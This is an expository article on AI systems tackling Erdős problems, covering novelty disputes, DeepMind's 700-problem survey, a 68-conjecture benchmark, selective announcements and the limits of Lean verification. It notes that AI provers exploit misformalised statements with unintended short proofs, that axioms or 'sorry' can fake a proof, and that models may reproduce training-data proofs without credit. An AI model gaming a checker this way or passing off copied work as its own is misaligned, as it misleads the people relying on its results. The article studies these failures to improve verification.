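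The same m must work for all the primes at once. An argument that chose a different m for each prime would contain the same error as the LLM's wrong answers to Nelson's question in First Proof. In Lean, that argument wouldn't have proved the stated theorem.

### Was it new?

KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that people thought AI had solved, searched for an earlier solution to Problem 728 and found none. Some users believed that a person's mathematical observation had gone into the second proof, but Barreto explained that it hadn't. Tao vouched for this, and forum users settled on calling the solution autonomous. No one could have settled the question by reading the proof or checking it in Lean, because an idea looks the same in a proof whether it came from a person or an AI system.

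Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the Lean proof on 6 January. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematics. He says ChatGPT wrote much of the text, and that he checked everything by hand to the standard he would want before submitting his own paper to a journal.

Tao said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on its first attempt. He described the solution as "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it. He knew of no earlier paper containing the result, but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. He explained the gap in the literature by saying that Erdős had misstated the problem and a sensible version had existed for only a few months, so hardly anybody had had a chance to solve it.

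The closest earlier work was by Carl Pomerance of Dartmouth College, who proved in 2015 that for each fixed k, m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m for almost all m. He too used Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave almost randomly. The proof for Problem 728 lets k grow with m and handles a more complicated divisor. When forum users asked Pomerance about it, he replied on 11 January that a small change to his argument, with one extra lemma, should give a similar result. The lemma was identical to one in the AI-generated proof. He wrote up the details in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2026), where he thanks Alexeev, Sothanaphan, Tao and Paul Pollack for, among other things, pointing out errors.

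The theorem for Problem 728 was new as far as anybody could find, but its method mostly wasn't. Barreto agrees. Feng and colleagues' paper, which he co-authored, records his view that this argument and those for three other problems closely follow earlier human ones.

### Problems 333 and 397

Problem 333, which Barreto had announced ten days before 728, concerns sets A that make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. It asks whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B. To reach every number up to N, B would need about √N members, since a set of that size has roughly N pairs.

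The answer is no, and it follows from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, three years before Erdős posed the question. They showed that most sets of a given size up to N can't be reached with a small B. Even a set with only about N^0.6 members, a tiny share of the numbers up to N when N is large, typically needs a B with around √N members. Joining such sets at larger and larger scales gives the infinite set A needed to answer Problem 333.

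KoishiChan posted the correction on Christmas Day. Feng and colleagues say their team could respond quickly because Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper earlier that month, in a run the company hadn't yet published. Barreto admitted the mistake, wrote that it was the second time he had "fallen for this", and asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches.

Problem 397 got further before anybody recognised it. The central binomial coefficients (2, 6, 20, 70 and so on) count the ways of choosing half of an even number of things. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for one product of these numbers to equal another product of different ones. There are infinitely many, because for any whole number k from 3 upwards, the product of the coefficients at positions k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 equals the product of those at positions k − 1, 2k and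 8k² − 8k + 1. When k = 3, the positions are 3, 4 and 50 on one side and 2, 6 and 49 on the other. The first two coefficients on each side multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 and 6 × 924 = 5,544. The 50th coefficient is exactly 3.96 times the 49th, and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, so the two products are equal.

Somani got this solution from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Aristotle formalised it, and Tao accepted it, according to eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*. Somebody later noticed that the problem was essentially Problem 3 from the first day of a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One person discussing the test on a forum had called the problem "too easy".

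Neither discovery made the proofs wrong, but both disproved the claim that nobody had solved the problem before, which a formal proof can't check. A search limited to research papers would have missed the olympiad question. Feng and colleagues found checking for earlier solutions the longest and most arduous part of their own work. They point out that mathematicians' results rarely turn out to repeat published work, and suggest that AI-generated solutions often do because many are too simple to have attracted attention when a person found them. For example, a passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, but its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

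They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without credit, as GPT-5 seems to have done with Alon's. The team searched Aletheia's logs for signs that it had opened the papers in question, but the logs don't record what a model learned in training.

### Tao's wiki

By January 2026 so many people were announcing solutions that Tao set up a wiki on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, to keep track of what AI had contributed. It has separate categories for solutions that came mainly from AI, joint work by people and AI tools, and supporting work such as literature searches and formalisations. For AI-generated solutions, it also matters whether anyone has found comparable earlier work. A claim that nobody competent has judged yet can appear as "pending assessment", which makes it visible to possible checkers without endorsing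 it.

Looking over the entries in January 2026, Tao saw a trade-off between how difficult a result was and how much of the work AI had done alone. The solutions that AI had found alone were short and mostly used standard techniques. Next came AI-generated improvements to existing arguments, such as turning a partial solution into a full one. Moderately complicated and new solutions tended to need a lot of back-and-forth between people and AI tools. For the hardest papers, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for code, numerical work, references or pictures. The unit distance proof, four months later, did not fit this pattern.

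The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises the caveats Tao attached to the wiki. The hardest problems are vastly harder than the easiest, and nobody has put much effort into many of the easier ones. A problem from 1975 may have had little or no attention in the fifty years since. Tao has also warned that successes go viral while failures mostly go unreported, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A long list of solved problems therefore doesn't show how often AI systems fail.

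The categories are provisional too. For example, Tao listed Somani's solution to Problem 281 as perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of an AI system solving an open problem. Soon afterwards, KoishiChan found that the result follows almost immediately from an old theorem by Rogers. The theorem was hard to find because the book containing it doesn't seem to be online and very few later papers mention it. Tao still considered the AI-generated proof "rather different" from the earlier one. Feng and colleagues call the result redundant with the literature, yet they also include it in their table of autonomous solutions. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an AI system can find its own proof of a theorem that isn't new.

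### What a forum catches and what it misses

A journal editor usually sends a paper to one or two specialists. They might have checked every line of the proof for Problem 281 without knowing of Rogers's theorem. Tao, who knows this area as well as almost anyone, didn't think of it either. An open forum is more likely to catch what a few specialists would miss because its checkers can have different expertise. For Problem 728, some people understood what Erdős probably meant, KoishiChan was good at finding old papers, Alexeev could work with the Lean proof, and Pomerance could compare it with his own work. They settled the problem's status within days, and anyone who later finds an earlier solution can still add it to the page.

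Barreto learned about the 1977 paper within hours partly by luck, because a team with an unpublished answer happened to be reading the site. The forum also gives a lot of weight to Tao's opinion. His acceptance of the proofs helped settle the status of 728 and was mentioned in the first reports about 397 and 281. Earlier solutions to two of these three problems turned up afterwards. Tao had judged the proofs correctly, but readers could easily have assumed he was also vouching for their novelty. This is a milder version of the problem with Feller's lectures, where his well-earned reputation made up for gaps in his arguments.

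Journal review is also more systematic than forum discussion. In First Proof's second round, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare to a journal's process, the referees read the answers blind. They had to assess correctness, novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and they could ask for revisions. On the forum, everybody can see who posted a proof and who has already praised it. People comment on whatever interests them, so a thread may contain a long argument about one lemma and nothing about the references. If nobody objects to a proof, several experts may have read it and found nothing wrong, or no expert may have read it at all.

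The second possibility has become more likely as the claims have grown longer. Bloom told Quanta Magazine in August 2026 that people were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system had found, checked and written up the proof. "But no human has read it," he said, "and no human is going to read it."

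## How often do AI-generated answers to Erdős problems hold up?

Nobody can give a single percentage, partly because many posted answers never get a competent reader. The closest estimate comes from Google DeepMind's survey of 700 open problems, which included failures as well as successes. Of the answers that an AI checker had passed and that people could then grade, slightly under a third were correct, and about one in fifteen answered the question Erdős had meant.

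### Seven hundred problems in a week

From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. The team had far too few experts to read 700 answers, so it relied on Aletheia's verifier, an AI component that checks whether a proof written in ordinary language might be right. The verifier passed 212 answers, and the team dropped the other 488.

A group of mathematicians then reviewed the 212 answers. Most weren't specialists in the relevant areas, and Feng and colleagues say the group prioritized speed, possibly making its judgements noisier. The group left 27 answers for a smaller team of experts, who checked them carefully and consulted outsiders when a proof was right but might not be new.

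Twelve of the 212 answers got no clear verdict, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, meaning the proof was valid for some literal reading of the problem. Only 13 of the 63 were meaningfully correct. These answered the question Erdős intended, either with Aletheia's own argument or by pointing to a published solution.

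The verifier's approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct, since more than two-thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong. More surprisingly, about four in five of the valid proofs settled the wrong question.

Some of those 50 misdirected proofs came from errors in the problem statements, as with Problem 75. More often, Aletheia used a legitimate but different meaning of a technical term, because the team hadn't given it the conventions on Bloom's site. For instance, "convolution" can mean combining a function's values at pairs of numbers that add up to n or at pairs that multiply to n, and a question that is hard under one meaning may be trivial under the other. The set-up was partly at fault, and a fuller prompt might have turned some of the 50 into attempts at the real problem, though presumably many of those attempts would have failed.

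### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

In five of the 13 cases, Aletheia found a published solution. In three more, including Problem 397, it worked out a solution itself, but people later found an earlier one. The other five results seemed new: complete solutions to Problems 652 and 1051, and answers to parts of Problems 654, 935 and 1040.

The count of new results was once nine, and the total of 13 was once substantially higher. Both numbers fell as the team searched the literature, and fell further after outside experts saw the solutions privately. Feng and colleagues attribute the drops to checking the literature, not to mistakes in the mathematics. They call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and find it highly plausible that people discovered the remaining AI-generated solutions years ago but never bothered to publish them. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported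 the split as four new solutions and nine old ones, so the count of new results may have dropped again.

Dividing 13 by 700 gives just under 2%, but it's hard to say what that percentage measures. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 13 include solutions Aletheia only looked up, and that the 700 are problems a website labelled open, without anyone having confirmed that each one was. Counting only apparently new results gives 5 out of 700, or 0.7%, and counting only complete solutions gives 2 out of 700. Neither figure has a sound denominator, because nobody knows how many of the 700 were unsolved and properly stated.

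The survey could also have missed correct answers. People didn't grade the 488 answers that the verifier had rejected, and the initial graders worked quickly. The share of gradable answers that were technically correct, 31.5%, is better defined, but it describes one system in one week, after that system had rejected most of its own answers.

The team's experts thought that none of the five new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The experts rated Problem 1051, about when certain infinite sums are irrational, a little higher, and mathematicians working with AI later generalised its solution in a paper. Feng and colleagues concluded that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions the team answered, but such experts had presumably been working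 on other things.

### The community's count

In February 2026 Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October. In the twenty months before Bloom added comments to his site, 111 problems changed from open to solved. That looks like a jump from five or six a month to about 25.

But AI mostly contributed by searching the literature. In many other cases, LLMs had combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. The magazine was confident that LLMs had produced "at least two" original proofs of unsolved problems with little human input. Feng and colleagues, writing at about the same time, listed eight problems that LLMs had fully resolved on their own. They evidently used a looser standard for autonomy than the magazine did.

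The site's totals are also hard to reconcile with the figure of 100. Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 on 31 October 2025, which leaves 420. By late January, Feng and colleagues counted 483 solved problems out of 1,179. Some of that increase of 63 may be problems that were already solved when they were added to the list. The rest of the 100 must come from October, from early February, or from a looser definition of "solved".

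Tao's wiki gives a finer breakdown, but its last data are from 30 June 2026 and its page says that it is no longer updated. Jiang and colleagues tallied the entries in September:

| What the AI did | Different problems |
|---|---|
| Produced an answer with little human involvement; nobody has found comparable earlier work | 57 |
| Produced an answer with little human involvement; comparable earlier work turned up afterwards | 24 |
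| Built on earlier work known beforehand, with little human involvement | 37 |
| Worked with people whose involvement was significant | 116 |
| Searched the literature | 77 |
| Formalised a statement or proof | 184 |
| Helped to rewrite or explain a proof | 9 |
| Helped with computation | 3 |

The first row's count of 57 includes partial, incorrect and unverified answers as well as full solutions. A problem can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count some problems more than once. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without getting anything worth posting.

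The first two rows give a rough estimate of how often an apparently original answer turns out to have a precedent. If no problem is in both rows, 24 of 81 such answers had one, or about 30%. In DeepMind's survey, three of eight did. More precedents may still be found, which would raise both shares and shrink the first row.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom used to object when people treated his site as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how hard people have tried to solve them. He later tried to remove those objections by building a benchmark with Epoch AI. From the 652 problems open in August 2026, he chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The chosen problems make up 68 conjectures. An earlier DeepMind search resolved nine of a fixed set of 353 problems, but that set was whatever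 volunteers had formalised by then.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had software tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human guidance. A model scored only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none.

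One of Astra's two successes was Problem 126. Given n different whole numbers, one adds each pair and counts the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős conjectured that as n grows, this count must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log n, whichever numbers are chosen, and Astra proved it.

The other, Problem 74, is about infinite graphs, which are infinite networks of points joined by lines. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that joined points have different colours. Suppose that any n points of the graph need only two colours after you delete a few of the lines between them, and that the number of deletions needed grows very slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slow the growth, the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours. Astra showed that if the growth is slow enough, the whole graph needs at most three.

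Astra also disproved Problem 1 during the benchmark run, but the result didn't count because it went over budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for the model, so the testers' software used the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real one. At the correct price, the disproof cost $405. The attempts that ran out of money had spent between $545 and $572, so Astra failed on most of the problems even with more than its intended budget.

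At a 3% success rate and $300 an attempt, each solution costs roughly $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important open problem. When they ran further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including Problem 1. The total cost was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

The benchmark measures how often a model can solve a hard problem. An attempt without a verified proof counts as a failure, whether the model gave up or confidently claimed success. DeepMind's grading instead measured how often a promising-looking answer was right. Somebody reading a new proof on Bloom's forum needs a figure like DeepMind's, but there is no recent one for Erdős problems.

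By late October, 17 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had been resolved. The benchmark's record includes every solution by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so 17 is not any model's score. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

### What announcements leave out

Most of what the public hears about AI and mathematics comes from announcements. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, that little of this evidence comes from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much human help the model had, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether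 a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true.

The extra attempts on the 68 conjectures show how much reporting bias can distort a result. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it eventually solved, so an announcement that covered only those problems could truthfully give a success rate of 70%. But the testers also made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 other conjectures. Including those attempts lowers the rate to about 7%.

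On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances by an internal version of Astra and put the cost of each at less than $2,000. As Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog, the announcement left out how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The published proofs would look the same whether every attempt worked or only one in fifty did, but the total cost would be at most $20,000 in the first case and could reach a million dollars in the second.

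Researchers' own papers are selective in a similar way. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. In those that disclosed a substantive use of AI, they found 717 records of named open problems, 71% of them labeled fully resolved. An AI model assigned these labels from the authors' descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics. Even if every claim were right, the 71% figure would be a poor measure of how often AI succeeds, because mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts. The count also leaves out papers whose authors used AI without disclosing it.

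In October, OpenAI released its model's work on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that an average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The 372 problems are about 9% of those attempted, but Leech and colleagues note that the company claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Full solutions therefore come to about 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, so the choice of problems probably matters a great deal. Since OpenAI selected which outputs to publish, the release can't show how often the model produced a confident proof that was wrong.

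Human help is harder to measure than money spent. A person who tries twenty prompts and posts the best answer has contributed judgement, even if they did none of the mathematics. Barreto and Price had to learn to make problems sound easy before GPT-5.2 made any progress on them. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results.

People may also help a model without knowing it. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 205 resembles, in spirit, a heuristic argument that van Doorn had posted in the problem's thread on Bloom's site. They don't say whether the model had seen the thread. If it had, its "autonomous" solution began with a hint from someone working on the same problem.

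That is also a case of possible contamination, the last item on Tao's list, because the answer, or most of it, may have been in the model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use only problems that were still open, and they plan to drop a problem from the comparison for any model trained after somebody solved it. This works better for their 68 problems than it would for the whole site, because most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention for decades and are less likely to have a forgotten solution in an old paper. Even so, they warn that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged old one.

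They add their own complaint to Tao's: nobody had been comparing different models on the same problems. When someone announces that a new model solved a problem, readers can't tell whether last year's model would have solved it too if it had been tried.

### Does more autonomy still mean easier problems?

In January 2026, Tao saw a trade-off in which AI solved only the easier problems on its own. That was a fair description at the time, and later judgements of those early solutions have been no more favourable. Looking back in November, Liu writes that they are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit, and describes Problem 728 as open but minor.

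The pattern may have been partly due to the order in which problems were solved. People were trying models on hundreds of problems at once, and the models solved the easiest ones first. A list drawn up in the first few weeks would therefore contain mostly easy problems, even if the models later solved harder ones.

Price got a solution to a 60-year-old problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. World-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The unit distance result followed in May. Astra's solutions to Problems 74 and 126 are clearer evidence, because Bloom had picked both problems for their difficulty and interest, and the testers fixed the conditions beforehand and gave no mathematical help. In October, OpenAI said that most of its new results had come from one prompt to one agent, according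 to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Two of the most striking October results were a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI said that neither came from its usual procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the first needed far more than three hours of computing.

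So there may still be a trade-off, but one that involves computing time instead of the human help in Tao's version. Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, for at most $271 each time. It solved Problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617. Two attempts at Problem 1 failed and two succeeded, one for $405 and the other for $1,384 after 84 hours.

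## What does checking a proof in Lean settle?

Lean checked every step of Astra's proofs of Problems 74 and 126, so nobody had to read them to find out whether the logic was sound. But somebody had to write all 68 conjectures in Lean before the test began, and a mistake in one could have made a valid proof worthless. With Lean, people can check the statement, which usually takes only a few lines, instead of the proof, which may run to thousands.

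### Statement, proof and kernel

Here is a small theorem in Lean, without its proof:

```
theorem two_odds (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and the hypotheses that a is odd and b is odd. (In Lean, the natural numbers are the whole numbers from 0 upwards.) The second line gives the conclusion, that a + b is even. The proof belongs after "by". The word "sorry" marks a gap, and Lean accepts the file with a warning, so people can outline a long proof and fill in the pieces later. Replacing "sorry" with `exact ha.add_odd hb` finishes this proof by applying a fact from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, to the two hypotheses.

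Longer proofs rely on tactics, which are programs that work out some of the steps. A tactic may have bugs, and an AI system may have written the whole proof, but you don't have to trust either. Lean turns the result into one fully explicit expression and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each inference against a fixed set of rules. The kernel could have bugs too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's library of formal statements, mentions one exploit, which no longer works.

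Every proof also relies on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The DeepMind library allows Lean's three standard ones: equivalent statements count as equal, you can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and you can treat objects as equal once you declare them equivalent. But anyone can add other axioms to a file. If someone adds the conjecture itself as an axiom, the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. "Sorry" works similarly, through an axiom called sorryAx that can prove any statement.

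### What formal proof prevents

Tao told Live Science that making AI systems write in a formal language solves most of the problem in principle. For example, the false proof about unit fractions is meant to show that a single number N works for every fraction between 0 and 1, so a Lean version has to supply N before it introduces any fraction. "Let N be the number of subtractions required" then produces an error, because there is no fraction yet to subtract from. Citing a lemma that doesn't exist, as several answers in First Proof did, also produces an error. Buzzard's loop, in which Lean reports the errors and the AI system tries again, depends on this feedback.

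Formal proof also changes whom mathematicians have to trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which nobody can personally check every result they need, so people rely on authors they know and journals they respect. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* explains that with Lean, people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct. A contributor's reputation doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, and neither would intimidation like Feller's.

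In Google DeepMind's survey of 700 problems, requiring Lean proofs would have ruled out the 137 flawed answers. The 50 valid answers to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask could still have passed, unless people had written and checked the formal statements beforehand.

### When 2 − 3 = 0

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs from the mathematics it is meant to express. Many come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting one natural number from another in Lean must give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0 rather than −1.

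The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Somebody might translate this as "there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which p − q is between 0 and 2." That is a fair translation in ordinary arithmetic. But if p and q are natural numbers in Lean, p − q is 0 whenever q is larger than p. The statement then follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because p can be 3 and q any larger prime. The kernel would be right to certify this proof, but it isn't a proof of the twin prime conjecture. Requiring p to be larger than q fixes the translation.

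Division can cause a similar problem because Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers. If the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which people have tested up to 10¹⁸, is stated with this kind of division, it can be proved in two lines. For n ≥ 5, both 4/n and 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 equal 0. For n = 3 and n = 4, both 4/n and 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2 equal 1.

Mistakes unrelated to Lean's arithmetic include missing conditions and swapped quantifiers. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the standard theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. One version is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, so it is false. The third replaces "there is an x such that for every y" with "for every y there is an x", so it only claims that each value of the function is at most some value of the function, which you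 can prove by choosing x = y. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

The false version is the less dangerous of the two bad versions in a textbook, because nobody will manage to prove it. For an open problem, the false version can be just as misleading as the other, because an AI system may disprove it and somebody may then announce that the conjecture itself is false.

### Formal Conjectures

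Google DeepMind's library, also called Formal Conjectures, is the main collection of open problems in Lean. By autumn 2026 it held 7,559 statements, 3,424 of them from the Erdős problems (a single problem can give rise to several). Contributors had fixed 291 misformalisations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts by cause:

| What went wrong | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formal version misrepresented the source | 140 | Leaving out a hypothesis that the source states |
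| The writer missed how Lean represents something | 103 | Requiring all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, when Lean includes endless zeros above the highest power |
| The source relied on an unwritten convention | 23 | A question that the author meant only for large numbers |
| The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | Problem 918, where one paper has "at most" and a later one drops it |
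| The writer misread Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket in Problem 1054 |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | Problem 728 |

Translation errors were far more common than errors in the sources. The first, second and fifth rows account for 252 of the 291. But the people who fixed these errors had Lean statements to inspect, and an error in a source is harder to notice.

These are only the errors that somebody noticed. The project requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to check every contribution. Even so, when the team rechecked a random sample of 100 statements that weren't open problems, it found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the original but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original. Only the last three could give a model credit for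 proving less than the original statement. A 14% error rate is still uncomfortable for a collection that experts had reviewed, and there is no obvious reason to expect hurriedly written statements to be better.

The project's main defence is to test its definitions the way programmers test code. Someone who defines a new kind of density, for example, also proves that the even numbers have density one half. Small supporting facts of this kind make up more than a third of the library. The team also runs AI provers on the open problems, and when a proof arrives suspiciously quickly, the statement often turns out to be wrong. Problem 978, about the values of polynomials, gained several conditions on Bloom's site after repeated attempts to formalise it.

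Another advantage of a statement written before the proof is that nobody could have tailored it to what the proof establishes. In 2026 people used the library's existing statements to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, and a solution to the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere. People on the forum had no such fixed statement for Problem 728, so they had to decide which version was intended when they already had a proof.

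### Problem 124

In November 2025, Alexeev ran Aristotle on the library's version of Problem 124, and it produced a Lean proof within hours. The problem takes a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and lists the powers of each (1, 3, 9, ...; 1, 4, 16, ...; and 1, 7, 49, ...). Suppose the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is then a sum of different entries from these lists. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions meet the condition exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

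The answer is yes. In increasing order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By a known result called Brown's criterion, you can make every whole number by adding entries from the list if it starts with 1 and each entry is at most 1 more than the total of the entries before it. If the next entry is x, the powers of d before it add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the geometric series formula. Over all the bases, these sums total at least x − 1, so the criterion holds.

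In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community's message board whether Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 was a big deal. Buzzard wanted two things checked "before everyone goes crazy": that the Lean statement matched Erdős's idea, and that nobody had already published a solution. He suspected a fault in the formal statement, and it did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, although Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

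Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. In the original 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues allowed only the powers above a chosen point and required the bases to have no common factor. The argument above needs the 1s at the start of the list, so it doesn't work without them. Erdős left this restriction out of two little-known problem collections in 1997, and Bloom's site used the 1997 wording. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Aristotle had solved the easier version, and its proof did not appear to bear on the harder one.

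Bloom still thought the proof was correct and answered a question that Erdős had asked in print. He put the problem's difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition, and wouldn't have been surprised to learn that it had appeared in one. It had been open for nearly thirty years, but he doubted that many people had thought about it seriously. He hadn't tried it himself when he added it to the site.

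### Problem 75

Comparing Erdős's papers was enough to reveal the easier wording of Problem 124. Aletheia's proof for Problem 75 was harder to dismiss because the problem was not trivial even with Erdős's flawed wording.

The problem is to find an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, and in which every finite part contains a large set of points with no lines between them. The second condition suggests that a few colours should be enough. Aletheia built such a graph. Each point is a pair (x, y), with x before y in a very large ordered set, and a line joins (x, y) to (y, z).

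In the finite part of the argument, we take any n of these pairs, toss a coin for each element in them, and keep each pair whose first element lands heads and whose second lands tails. No line can join two of the pairs we keep, because the element they share would have to be both heads and tails. On average we keep a quarter of the pairs, so some sequence of tosses keeps at least n/4. The rest of the proof shows that the whole graph needs exactly ℵ₁ colours under the continuum hypothesis, a common extra assumption about infinite sets.

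All of this is correct, and Lean could have certified it against a formal statement that followed Erdős's printed sentence word for word. Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification can't help with a misconceived question or with the search for earlier solutions.

### Nine out of 353

Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, but another team at Google DeepMind required Lean from the start. For *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 open Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures. The agent solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting what the team spent on the other 344.

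In the full agent, copies of Google's Gemini model drafted proofs with gaps, other copies rated the drafts, and a selection process built on the best. A specialised prover called AlphaProof worked on the gaps. The team then tried a much simpler agent on the nine problems that the full agent had solved. One model wrote a proof, Lean returned the errors, and the model tried again. This basic agent also solved all nine.

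In a detailed comparison on six problem statements, the full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent on Problems 125 and 138, but roughly twice as much on the others. The team hadn't expected the basic agent to do so well, and credits better language models and the feedback from Lean. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent running on smaller models solved any of the problems. Since the basic agent was tested only on problems the full agent had already solved, the comparison can't show whether it would have solved the same nine, or others, if it had tried all 353.

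Feedback from Lean also helps on easier material. Of the 100 Formal Conjectures statements that aren't open problems, Claude Opus 5 proved 39% when it couldn't run Lean and 68% when it could run Lean as it worked.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also found faulty statements, in Problem 125 and in the first part of Problem 741, which depends on the definition of density Erdős had in mind. They describe their agents as powerful tools for detecting misformalisations. This makes sense, since the agents search for any proof the kernel will accept, intended or not, and a badly worded statement often has a shorter proof than the intended one. Somebody still has to read each proof and decide whether the problem was easy or the statement was wrong.

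Their failures were useful in a way that Aletheia's weren't. When an unfinished formal proof has one gap, the rest is already correct, so a mathematician can start with the gap, whereas an unfinished proof in ordinary prose might be wrong anywhere.

The method is limited by what Mathlib covers. Its successes are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and optimisation, where the library is well developed. In the discussion of Problem 124, Buzzard gave the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture as an example of what was missing. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal. In November 2025 Mathlib included the curves but neither quantity, so anyone who wanted to state the conjecture in Lean had to define both quantities first.

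### Automatic formalisation

AI systems can also find a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean. Automatic formalisation, or autoformalisation, means using AI for that translation, whether a person or a machine wrote the original proof. Aristotle translated a proof for Problem 728 in January 2026.

The method improved quickly over the following months. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported on 21 June that AI was finishing almost every formalisation task in one of his number theory projects within hours. Weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for such tasks. On 26 June, Alexeev announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, with no assumptions beyond the standard axioms.

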